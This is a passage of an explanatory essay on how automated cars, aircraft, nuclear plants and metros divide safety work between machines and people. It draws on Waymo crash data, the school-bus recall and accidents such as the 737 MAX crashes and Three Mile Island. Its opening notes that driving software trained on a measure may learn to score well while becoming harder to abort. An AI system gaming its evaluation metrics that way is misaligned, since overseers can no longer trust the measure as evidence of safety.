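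Another difficulty is that developers may train software to do well on the measures. A car rewarded for making its intention clear might learn to commit to a manoeuvre early, which looks good to an observer but makes the manoeuvre hard to abort. Shinde and colleagues say that a developer who uses a measure in training cannot also count it as independent evidence of safety. A separate monitor has to judge how the finished car behaves. For the same reason, fault tests should not come from a simulator that shares its assumptions with the driving software. The proposal offers a method but no test results, so it is not yet known whether cars with better scores have fewer crashes.

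### Why driving more miles is not enough

A developer might try to avoid these arguments by driving until the record speaks for itself. Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). If the fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

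e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n

In 2023 the United States had 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles. If each death is counted as a separate crash, a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000126, or about 238 million miles, without a fatal crash to show that its rate is lower. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using an earlier rate of 1.09 deaths to arrive at 275 million miles.

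Those distances assume no fatal crashes. With one fatal crash, the fleet would need about 376 million miles in total, and with two, about 500 million. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, they would still have some fatal crashes, and would need more than 5 billion miles for a 50 per cent chance of proving the difference. At four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026, that would take about 26 years.

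The formula also assumes that the cars stay the same, but developers change their software every few weeks. According to NHTSA's record of the first school-bus recall, Waymo broadly deployed its August 2025 release in mid-September and began replacing it on 5 November. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so that release probably covered about 15 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance would show only that the rate was below 20 per 100 million miles, a limit about 16 times the national figure.

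Miles driven on earlier releases still provide some evidence, because most of the software carries over from one release to the next. But a developer who relies on them needs a safety case for the update, arguing that the changes did not affect the behaviour in question, because no number of earlier miles can establish that.

### Waymo's crash record

Serious crashes are more common than fatal ones, so comparing a fleet's rate with that of human drivers takes far fewer miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same areas. The rates below are crashes per million miles, counting every crashed vehicle regardless of fault.

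| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |

The intervals were recalculated from approximate crash counts, assuming that the human benchmark is exact. The top row has the widest interval because it is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Even the smallest reduction in that interval is large.

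Waymo has tried to make the comparison fair. It weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the count of human injury crashes because people do not report about a third of them. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably favours the human drivers. But its benchmark for crashes causing any injury depends on a national estimate of under-reporting that may be wrong for these cities.

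The comparison leaves out several things:

- It covers ordinary streets, not freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways.
- It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed.
- It excludes cars that were parked in a valid space.
- It does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.
- It does not give deaths a separate rate, because Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

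The last point holds even though 271.3 million is more than 238 million. The lower figure requires a perfect record and unchanged software, and it comes from a national death rate that includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo itself advises against comparing its city driving with national averages.

Waymo's benchmark also includes all drivers, whereas the European rules refer to a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The closest substitute is a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles. Compared with drivers of recent models, Waymo's cars had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. This comparison does not exclude drunk or inattentive drivers, but it suggests that old vehicles in the general benchmark explain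 little of the difference.

The results for rear-end crashes are less encouraging. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The figures do not show which vehicle was in front. If other drivers are running into Waymo's cars, one possible reason is that the cars brake unexpectedly, which is what the Predictability checks are for.

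The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion about crashes in general after studying about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Austin was the exception, with a higher rate, but Waymo opened to the public there only in 2025, so that result probably rests on few miles. The company's own figures to June 2026 show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different outcome and different years.

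According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The record, though good evidence about these streets, is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would drive in a new city with icy roads.

#### Whose record it is

All of these figures measure the cars together with the people who help them. Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely, and the crash rates do not measure how the cars would perform without it. The cars might do worse, or in some cases better, since an agent's wrong answer once led a car past a school bus in Austin.

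A collision in Santa Monica shows how work can be divided between an automated car and a remote human. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from between stopped vehicles near her school. The car had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked by itself. Afterwards, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent called the emergency services and directed the car to move to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries.

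*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claims that the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that in Waymo's model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The figures are a good argument that the car reacted well. But the modelled driver faces the same situation as the car, and a careful person who saw children, a crossing guard and a queue of parents' cars might already have slowed down. NHTSA is investigating whether the car's behaviour near the school was appropriate.

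### The school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses tests the claim that engineers can correct a fault once for every car.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Given how many miles the fleet was driving, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

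Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of the software. The August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do, and this affected an existing feature meant to keep the cars from holding up buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Tests of either part alone might well have missed this.

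Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It had linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, all within seven weeks, and to no collisions. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents in total. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025.

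The Atlanta count begins three months before the August release. If any of those nine incidents happened before the release, its changes cannot explain them all. The remote agent's mistake in January had another cause. Waymo may therefore have corrected the fault it found without correcting the behaviour, because a car could pass a bus for more than one reason.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall has worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times. NHTSA has not yet determined why most of the known incidents came after the fix, or whether the fix was adequate.

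Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026 counts in its favour, because after 12 citations in seven weeks, several months of school without one would be very unlikely if nothing had changed. But citations depend on somebody noticing the violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras, whereas Atlanta relied on people who happened to see the cars.

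#### Driving less until the fix works

An operator that doubts its software can shrink the operational design domain while engineers work on the software. Waymo did this for two other faults. It restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's recall notice. The company also tightened its weather limits and updated its maps after a car drove into standing water, according to another NHTSA notice.

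Waymo did not do the same for school buses. Austin's school district asked it to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo refused, saying that its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers. Koopman thinks the cars' record was "dramatically worse", perhaps by a factor of ten, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Settling the disagreement would require data on how often the cars met a stopped bus and behaved correctly. Waymo has said only that its cars safely handle "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week.

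Koopman mentions other measures Waymo could have taken, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from the buses. He also asks whether the faults were old or new. If they were new, he argues, the miles Waymo had driven on earlier software did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's account of the August release suggests that his argument applies to at least some of the faults.

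#### A good average and a repeated fault

The school-bus incidents barely affect Waymo's crash rates, because the cars did not hit anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. Fifty illegal passes would then add an expected 0.005 injuries to a record of about 180 injury crashes, which is too small a difference to detect by comparing crash rates.

The fault was still important. The law specifies exactly what drivers must do at a stopped school bus, the situation recurs every school day, and the children at risk have no say in the matter. Koopman notes that a human driver with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence, whereas Waymo has faced no visible penalty from state regulators.

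Waymo's supporters can reply that taking its cars off the road would leave more driving to people, who crash more often. That is a serious objection to suspending the whole service for months, but a much weaker one to stopping for a couple of hours around the school run in one city, or routing cars away from buses. A safety case should therefore make separate claims about average performance and about each known hazard, so that meeting one claim cannot excuse failing another.

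### Testing people to the same standard

If a safety case relies on a person, it also needs evidence about that person's performance. A company could test remote agents much as it tests computers, by slipping staged requests into their ordinary work. The equivalent test for a Level 3 driver would be an unexpected transition demand after weeks of normal use rather than after minutes in a simulator.

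The same statistics would apply to the agents. If they answer all 300 staged questions about school buses correctly, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they are wrong less than about 1 per cent of the time. At 1,000 real questions a week, that error rate could still mean about ten wrong answers. The evidence would also go out of date as staff left, procedures changed or the cars began sending different questions, just as evidence about software does after an update.

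Not much of this evidence is public. The experiments on takeover times provide little evidence about long-term users, and none of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned would say how often its remote staff intervene. Waymo reports that an independent audit found its remote assistance programme in line with industry best practice. That finding is useful, but it does not establish the programme's error rate.

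Regulators have tended to require conditions in which people should perform well. Germany requires a qualified technical supervisor, China sets a minimum number of remote officers per car, and Regulation No. 157 requires the car to check that the driver is attentive. None of these requirements measures how often the person succeeds. An assessor reviewing a safety case under the new UN rules could ask for that success rate wherever the argument depends on a person, but the rules contain little about remote staff that would prompt an assessor to ask.

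In the United States, NHTSA is preparing requirements for how automated vehicles behave, with tests to measure their performance. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. The agency hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term. It will have to decide whether a car may call a remote agent during the test. If so, a pass will show only what the car and that agent can do together during that test.

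## What aircraft, nuclear plants and trains show

Other industries divided work between machines and people long before carmakers did, and they divided it in different ways. Some metros run trains with no staff on board. Regulators require two pilots in an airliner that can land itself. Nuclear plants keep a crew in the control room but are designed to cope without them for half an hour. Three features explain most of these differences: how much time there is to act, whether the machine has a safe stopped state, and how much control the operator has over the machine's surroundings.

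| | Time to act | Safe stopped state | Control of the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Seconds near the ground or another aircraft; often minutes or hours in cruise | None until it has landed | Controllers separate the traffic, but nobody controls the weather |
| Nuclear plant | Seconds to stop the chain reaction; hours or days to manage the remaining heat | Partial, because the fuel still needs cooling | High inside the fence, except for earthquakes and floods |
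| Unattended metro | Seconds to brake; usually minutes or more once stopped | Yes, in most places | High, thanks to fences, tunnels and often platform doors |
| Road vehicle | Often a few seconds | Depends on where it stops | Low, because almost anyone may use the road |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner has to keep flying when part of its automation fails, so designers usually count on the pilots to take over. Designers also factor in the pilots' response when they rate hazards, much as car engineers do with controllability. On the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to one fault correctly and immediately.

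The fault involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS worked only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and that a high reading from either of two angle sensors could set it off. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

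Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the tail's movement, immediately relieve the extra force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. That procedure included cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. American certification guidance allowed all these assumptions.

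Boeing used a simulator to test its assumptions about how pilots would respond. But its engineers moved the simulated tail directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In flight, a faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots therefore faced a much clearer problem than airline crews would.

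On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence began on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Its crew cut power to the tail motor, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

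A third crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous trip, with the same fault, and landed safely. After several nose-down pushes, they noticed that the tail was moving by itself. The captain cut power to the motor that moved it, restored the power, saw the problem return and cut the power again. According to the NTSB, none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

Indonesia's investigators told the victims' families that the assumptions had followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", as reported in The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). They also blamed certification failures by the American regulator and many errors by the airline's pilots and mechanics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

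The Lion Air pilots were awake, trained and already flying by hand, and they had several minutes to respond, but they lacked a clear indication of which problem to solve first. Experiments that measure how quickly a driver grabs the wheel would not detect this kind of failure.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers test their assumptions against every alert a fault could produce, and that aircraft show pilots more clearly what to do first. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Volume II* (2026), from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, lists a related new task to bring the warning systems of existing large aircraft as close as possible to current certification standards.

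### Air France Flight 447

Unlike MCAS, which acted when it should not have, the automation on Air France Flight 447 stopped when the crew most needed help. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on 1 June 2009 while the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling.

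The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls. They could have kept the aircraft flying by holding roughly the same pitch and engine power. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

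According to the NTSB, the BEA concluded that the successive failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes quickly or find the right procedure. The stall warning was also confusing because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

This is close to the situation Bainbridge described in process plants, where the operator has to take over when the job is hardest. But the first step of the correct response was simple enough to automate. The aircraft had no safe way to stop, but an autopilot that held pitch and power for a minute would have kept it flying safely and given the crew time to work out what was wrong.

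### When the machine has the final say

In aviation, the machine sometimes has more authority than the person, mainly when a collision is seconds away. One example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Their pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground.

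The system locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map and continually predicts the path it would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that escape path is about to touch the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre itself and then returns control to the pilot. It does the job of the simple checker in a simplex architecture, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

Avoiding a crash ranks third among the design aims of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system therefore waits until nearly any pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. In 2016, it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student passed out in a turn. Its developers credit it with saving at least ten pilots.

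A mid-air collision over Überlingen in southern Germany settled whether controllers or onboard collision-avoidance systems should have priority when their instructions conflict. Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same height. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone while technicians worked on his equipment, noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

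The German investigator, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the Tupolev's crew had followed the controller's instruction, which contradicted the system's. It also criticised the rules for being incomplete and partly contradictory about such conflicts, and the Swiss company for tolerating having one controller on duty at night. The International Civil Aviation Organization then made it explicit that pilots must follow the system's instruction even if a controller tells them to do something else.

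The onboard system should take priority because it has better information at that moment. It updates about once a second, and the two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio which will climb and which will descend. The controller sees older data and may not know what instructions the systems have given. But the paired instructions work only if both crews follow them. A pilot with good reasons to follow the controller instead could cause them to fail, as the Tupolev's crew did.

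Even so, on most airliners a pilot still flies the avoidance manoeuvre that the system chooses, and the system's designers allow about five seconds for the first response. This is reasonable to ask of someone already in the cockpit and trained to respond to a single spoken command. Diagnosing several alerts is a very different task.

### Flying with one pilot at the controls

On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two remain at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which the industry calls *extended minimum-crew operations*. EASA explains that EU rules currently require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

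EASA commissioned a study of whether the new arrangement could be as safe as the present one. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They identified several things that the second pilot does simply by being there and awake:

- *Notice that the other pilot is ill.* In an earlier simulation, a colleague took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten and colleagues found that cameras and heart-rate sensors cannot yet do this as well, partly because a colleague can ask questions.
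- *Catch mistakes.* In one simulated failure, a pilot flying alone made an error in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the other pilot returned.
- *Be ready to help.* People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, so the resting pilot should not take control or join in decisions straight away.
- *Cover for a short absence.* The proposed solo periods last 120 to 150 minutes, while healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

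The last item matters because a pilot who cannot wait has to leave the controls to someone who may have just woken up. A sudden loss of cabin pressure is worse. At 35,000 feet, it typically leaves people usefully conscious for 15 to 30 seconds, during which the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

Some of the evidence was weaker. The simulator experiment on sleep inertia found no effect on how crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest, but it had few participants. Manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of all their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how much those systems would help.

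EASA concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with present cockpits. This finding concerns the available proof and leaves open whether a future cockpit could meet the standard. EASA first wants to develop better monitoring and workload aids and gain experience with them in cockpits that still have two pilots.

In January 2025, EASA postponed its target for a decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The rulemaking task, which had aimed to permit solo flying in cruise, now concerns "smart cockpits", and the 2026 edition of EASA's safety plan lists it as on hold at 31 October 2025. That status could change soon, because EASA expects a fully revised plan towards the end of 2026, to apply from 2027 (*European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I*, 2025).

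Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration recently ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let pilots fly certain Cessna business jets alone. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft.

A Level 3 driver and a sleeping co-pilot have both stopped paying attention but may have to take over again. The car can stop within half a minute of issuing a takeover request, but the aircraft may need another hour or more to reach a runway. For this reason, the EU does not yet allow a flight to rely on a single awake pilot.

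### Automatic shutdown and the 30-minute rule

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction much faster than an operator could read the instruments. Sensors measure conditions such as neutron levels, pressure, temperature and the flow of cooling water. Many plants have four separate channels for each measurement and shut down when the readings from any two cross a limit. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A shutdown signal or a power failure cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall in by their own weight within a few seconds.

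With voting, one faulty sensor can neither shut the plant down by itself nor prevent a shutdown. MCAS had no such vote, so one bad sensor could trigger it. If each channel independently failed to respond one time in 100, at least three of the four would fail together about four times in a million. As with duplicate sensors on a car, this calculation does not hold if the channels share a weakness.

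After the chain reaction stops, people or machines must keep cooling the fuel for days to keep the plant safe. Radioactive decay still produces 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown, and about half a per cent a day later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour.

Regulators therefore ask how long a nuclear plant can manage before anyone has to act. In the safety analysis, engineers must show that the automatic systems are enough even if operators do nothing useful during an initial period. This is usually called giving *no credit* for operator action, though operators may still act in reality.

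In Canada, the nuclear regulator's design requirements, REGDOC-2.5.2, give operators 30 minutes to act in the control room and one hour to act elsewhere in the plant, counted from a clear indication that they need to act. Germany's Safety Requirements for Nuclear Power Plants also use 30 minutes as the general rule for design-basis accidents. In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's Safety Assessment Principles call for automatic protection against faults that need a response in less than about 30 minutes. The United States has no single period for every plant and accident. An industry standard there, ANS-58.8, bases the time on the type of event and action. Westinghouse designed its newer AP1000 reactor to keep the fuel cool for 72 hours after a design-basis accident without operator action.

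These rules protect against operators who act too late or not at all, but much less against operators who do the wrong thing.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether it was receiving electrical power to open.

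After about two minutes, emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor, as designed. An instrument seemed to show too much water in the system. The operators had been trained to avoid this, so a few minutes into the accident they switched off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. It took them more than two hours to isolate the stuck valve. By then the top of the core had dried out, and about half the core eventually melted.

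The presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been relatively insignificant if the staff had left the emergency cooling on. It did not put their mistake down to simple carelessness, because their training and procedures were poor and more than 100 alarms had sounded within minutes. In 1977, a valve of the kind involved in the accident had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also reduced the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and escaped serious damage, but nobody gave Three Mile Island a clear warning.

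Operators sometimes need to be able to stop the pumps, because forcing in water can cause damage of its own. American plants therefore adopted stricter conditions for reducing the flow rather than banning it. Operators had to confirm, for example, that the water in the reactor was well below its boiling point. New procedures also let them respond to symptoms such as falling pressure without first identifying the cause.

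### When the plan runs out

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 affected two neighbouring Japanese nuclear plants differently. At Fukushima Daiichi, the operating reactors shut down automatically, but the tsunami that followed knocked out almost all the power the plant needed for cooling. Staff connected car batteries to instruments and used fire engines to pump in seawater, but they could not restore enough cooling in time, and three cores melted.

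At Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres away, the tsunami disabled cooling at three of the four reactors, but one outside power line survived. Workers replaced damaged motors and laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in a little over two days. All four reactors reached a stable, cold state without a meltdown.

No automatic system could have found spare motors and decided where to run the cable. But the staff at Daini also had a source of electricity and automatic or installed equipment that kept the fuel covered while they worked, both of which their colleagues at Daiichi mostly lacked. The Daini case is good evidence for human fallback over hours and days, but Three Mile Island gives good reason not to let people easily reverse an automatic response in its first minutes.

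### Trains with no staff on board

A train is easier to automate than a car because it does not need to steer and can nearly always stop. The international standard IEC 62290 grades automation from 0 to 4. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, but a driver remains in the cab. At grade 3, a member of staff travels on board but does not normally drive. At grade 4, the train may have no staff on board. Lille opened such a metro in 1983, and by 2018 the world had more than 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro lines.

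On these lines, the signalling system tells each train how far it may safely travel. An onboard computer compares that limit with the train's speed and braking ability, and applies the brakes if the train gets too close to the limit. The train also stops if it loses contact with the system. The calculation resembles the one for minimum following distance between cars. But when a train stops, the system can hold back the next one because it controls every train on the line, whereas a stopped car can't control the driver behind it.

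Fences and tunnels keep most people off the track, and many lines have platform doors that open only when a train is in place. The software therefore mainly has to monitor where the trains are and whether the doors have closed, and does not need to predict whether a pedestrian will step out.

People still do a great deal of work. Control-room staff adjust the service, watch platforms through cameras and speak to passengers over intercoms. They decide whether to restart a stopped train, cut power to the track before an evacuation, and send someone to drive a broken train by hand. They also handle cases where stopping is the wrong response. For example, a train on fire in a tunnel should usually continue to the next station, where passengers can get out.

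Comparable accident rates for attended and unattended lines are hard to find. Unattended lines also tend to be newer and more likely to have platform doors, so a simple comparison would not isolate the effect of removing the driver. Individual accidents are more informative about what can still go wrong:

- In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire kept a direction command from reaching an unattended train's motors. The train left a terminal backwards and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people.
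- In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an automated train carrying passengers collided with an empty one that a member of staff was driving by hand after a fault. More than 200 people suffered injuries. Malaysia's transport ministry blamed human error.
- In Shanghai in 2022, a passenger died after becoming trapped between a train and the platform doors on a fully automated line.

The Yokohama accident was a plain design failure, since a broken wire should have stopped the train. In Kuala Lumpur, the danger came from the fallback, because manual driving removed some of the automatic protection that kept the trains apart. The Shanghai accident happened on the platform, where passengers have to enter the otherwise closed system.

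A driver does not reliably compensate for failed signalling either. In Washington in 2009, a track sensor failed to detect a stationary metro train, and another train, running automatically with an operator in the cab, hit it from behind. The operator had applied the emergency brake, but too late to prevent the crash, which killed her and eight passengers.

Some unattended trains run on less protected tracks. Since 2018, the mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains in a remote part of Western Australia, on a private network that includes level crossings. The company can put cameras and barriers at those few crossings, but people and vehicles can cross anywhere along a city street.

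### What transfers to road vehicles

The nuclear rule on operator action transfers well to cars, but its 30-minute period is too long for a car that can stop in less than 30 seconds. A developer could instead assume that nobody helps between the fault and the end of the stop, and show that the car can handle every fault in its safety case under that assumption. UN Regulation No. 157 only partly meets this standard, because it still allows the plan for an ordinary fault to include the driver's response. If the car stops somewhere dangerous, the period should continue until it has reached a better place, because a car stopped on a railway crossing, like a reactor without cooling, is not in a final safe state.

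The lesson of the 737 MAX applies directly to autonomous systems. Anyone who relies on a person's response to a fault should test it with the actual fault and everything that accompanies it. For a Level 3 car, that might mean a failed sensor, several warning lights and a car that is pulling to one side. For a remote assistant, it might mean a poor camera image during a rush of requests. Testing a driver with only a transition demand in a quiet simulator would repeat the flaw in Boeing's test, in which the tail moved without the alerts that a real sensor failure would set off.

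The priority rule that followed Überlingen applies only partly to cars. It suits advice that a car can check against its own sensors, but not questions like the one about the school bus in Austin. In such cases the car can at least wait, unlike an aircraft seconds from a collision. A car also cannot agree on a manoeuvre with a pedestrian, as the two aircraft's systems can with each other.

Automatic emergency braking in cars is similar to automatic ground collision avoidance in aircraft, but it is harder to get right. Terrain is mapped and does not move, while cars routinely pass within a metre or two of things that might. A braking system that waits until the last moment therefore has little warning, and one that acts earlier will often brake unnecessarily.

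The metro's safety record is the least applicable to driverless cars. Metro trains need little judgement because their owners keep people and other traffic off the track, and stopping is safe because the signalling protects a stopped train. A driverless car has neither advantage on an ordinary road. Cities could provide some of both, for example by reserving lanes or by letting dispatchers keep driverless cars out of streets that firefighters are using. These measures would leave the car with fewer situations to interpret, but they would reduce flexibility and take up road space.

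Road regulators should not simply copy aviation's reluctance to remove a person from the cockpit. Airliners with two pilots are already so safe that a change could easily make them worse, and an airliner cannot stop in flight if a lone pilot falls ill. Human drivers are much less safe, and a car can usually stop. Evidence that would not come close to justifying an airliner without pilots could therefore be enough to show that a driverless car is a clear improvement.

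The experience at Fukushima Daini supports combined designs, in which people take over once the machine has reached a safe state. But the workers at Daini had days to act, while people helping a stopped car may have only until the next ambulance arrives.

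## Does accountability require a person who can intervene?

Some people want a person in reserve even if that person seldom prevents an accident. If a machine kills someone, they want somebody to answer for it. Their demand combines three claims:

1. Somebody must be answerable for what the machine does.
2. Somebody must be able to intervene while it operates.
3. The same person must do both.

Someone can be accountable for a failure without being able to intervene when it happens. If a badly maintained lift falls, nobody inside could have stopped it, but a court can still hold the owner or the maintenance firm responsible because they had control earlier, when they decided how often to inspect the cable. Being able to intervene doesn't make someone accountable either. Train passengers can pull the emergency handle, but nobody blames them when the train goes too fast. In Austin, a police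 officer took control of a Waymo car that had blocked an ambulance, but this did not make the officer responsible for the blockage.

Accountability can mean having to explain what happened, pay for the damage or accept punishment. A company can do the first two without anyone at the controls. Punishing an individual is harder, because criminal law usually requires that the accused knew of a danger, or should have known, and had a fair chance to avoid it. This is often easiest to prove about the person at the controls, which may be why people confuse the three meanings.

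Philosophers worry about a *responsibility gap* when software that learns from examples causes harm that no engineer, owner or user could have foreseen. Sometimes there may be nobody to punish, as with other accidents. But the law can make a company pay for harm without proof of fault, and a company that releases software it cannot predict can be held responsible for that choice. Adding an operator who couldn't have foreseen the failure either would not close the gap. Requiring a person who can intervene therefore has to be justified separately, by whether that person makes the system safer.

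### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines the phrase using theories of free will. The paper starts from the idea that people control their actions when they can respond to reasons and the way they decide is their own. A person acting under a phobia causes their own behaviour but does not control it in this sense.

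Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these ideas into two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible.

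Neither condition requires anyone to act at the last moment. Tracing makes a drunk driver responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, even if the driver could not control the car by then. Someone can also be present without being in control, if their job is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

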